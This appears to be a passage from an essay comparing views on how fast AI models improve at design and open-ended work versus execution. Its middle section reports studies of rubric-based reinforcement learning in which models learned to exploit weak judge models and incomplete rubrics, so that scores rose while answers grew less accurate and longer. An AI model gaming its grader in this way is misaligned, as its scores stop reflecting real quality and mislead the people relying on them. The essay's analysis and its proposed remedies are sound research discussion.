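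Developers also train models directly on work that has no automatic check. They usually use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judge model marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this method as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using a rubric judge to train a model to write research reports.

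In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing without new data, human ratings or a stronger model to learn from. People preferred its writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method relies on good work often being easier to judge than to produce.

However, judges make mistakes, and models learn to exploit those mistakes during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

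A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding something, so an answer could include every required item, ignore every prohibition and still score about 0.9. This panel also consisted of models, so its preferences may not match those of doctors or scientists.

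A software design could fail in the same way. A rubric can easily award points for a test plan, a security section and a diagram, but it is much harder to list every component that a good designer would leave out. This weakens Todd's claim that the usual methods still work but take longer, because extra training with a poor reward can make a model worse while its score keeps rising.

Researchers are working on remedies. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on a fixed list. LLM judges are also fairly good already. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the best scored 94.7 on checking research reports and 89.4 on checking agents' coding work. But for goal setting, someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric.

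### A divide based on feedback

Perhaps the important divide is between work with reliable feedback and work without it, rather than between execution and design. If progress depends on good feedback, method design with a reliable score should improve about as fast as execution, and execution without a reliable check should fall behind. This would explain why TasteVal's compute multiplier and METR's time horizon double at similar rates, and why models found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture while still writing mediocre research questions. ronbodkin's assumptions also fit, since they divide research taste into what researchers can measure and what they can't.

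Greenblatt says agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, which fits either explanation. But some evidence suggests that feedback isn't the whole explanation. No program can score a study design in political science, yet models' designs overtook Snyder's within a few years. Jaffe and Sherburn's small test with a hidden metric also showed no slowdown. In both cases, models progressed quickly without a ready-made score, as Todd would expect.

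### Predictions for the next models

The three views imply different things about models released over the next year or so. Their defenders haven't made predictions about these particular tests, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Kind of work | If design stays behind | If Todd is right | If feedback matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open method, quick score (TasteVal) | Progress slows when models run out of known techniques | Fast progress continues | Progress keeps pace with execution |
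| Exact instructions, slow check (moving the shop's customer records) | As fast as other execution | Fast, with a modest lag | Slower than other execution |
| Open goal, human judges (SnyderBench's questions) | Models stay well below experts | Models close much of the gap | Little progress until someone finds a better way to judge |

Todd's forecast for philosophical arguments can be tested more exactly. GPT-5's average loss was 0.211 in August 2025, and the human level was about 0.15. If Todd's chart uses the same human level and the loss falls in a straight line to that level by spring 2028, the best models should reach about 0.165 by August 2027. A loss still near 0.2 would suggest that the skill is improving much more slowly than Todd expects.

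The task in the table's second row would best distinguish the feedback view from the view that design is the obstacle, because it is slow to check but requires no design. Researchers could avoid waiting months for an audit by using past data transfers whose hidden errors have since been found. They could then see whether newer models are improving at avoiding those errors as fast as at ordinary coding. They would have to keep the cases secret, because a developer who trained on them would be giving the model fast feedback on the task.
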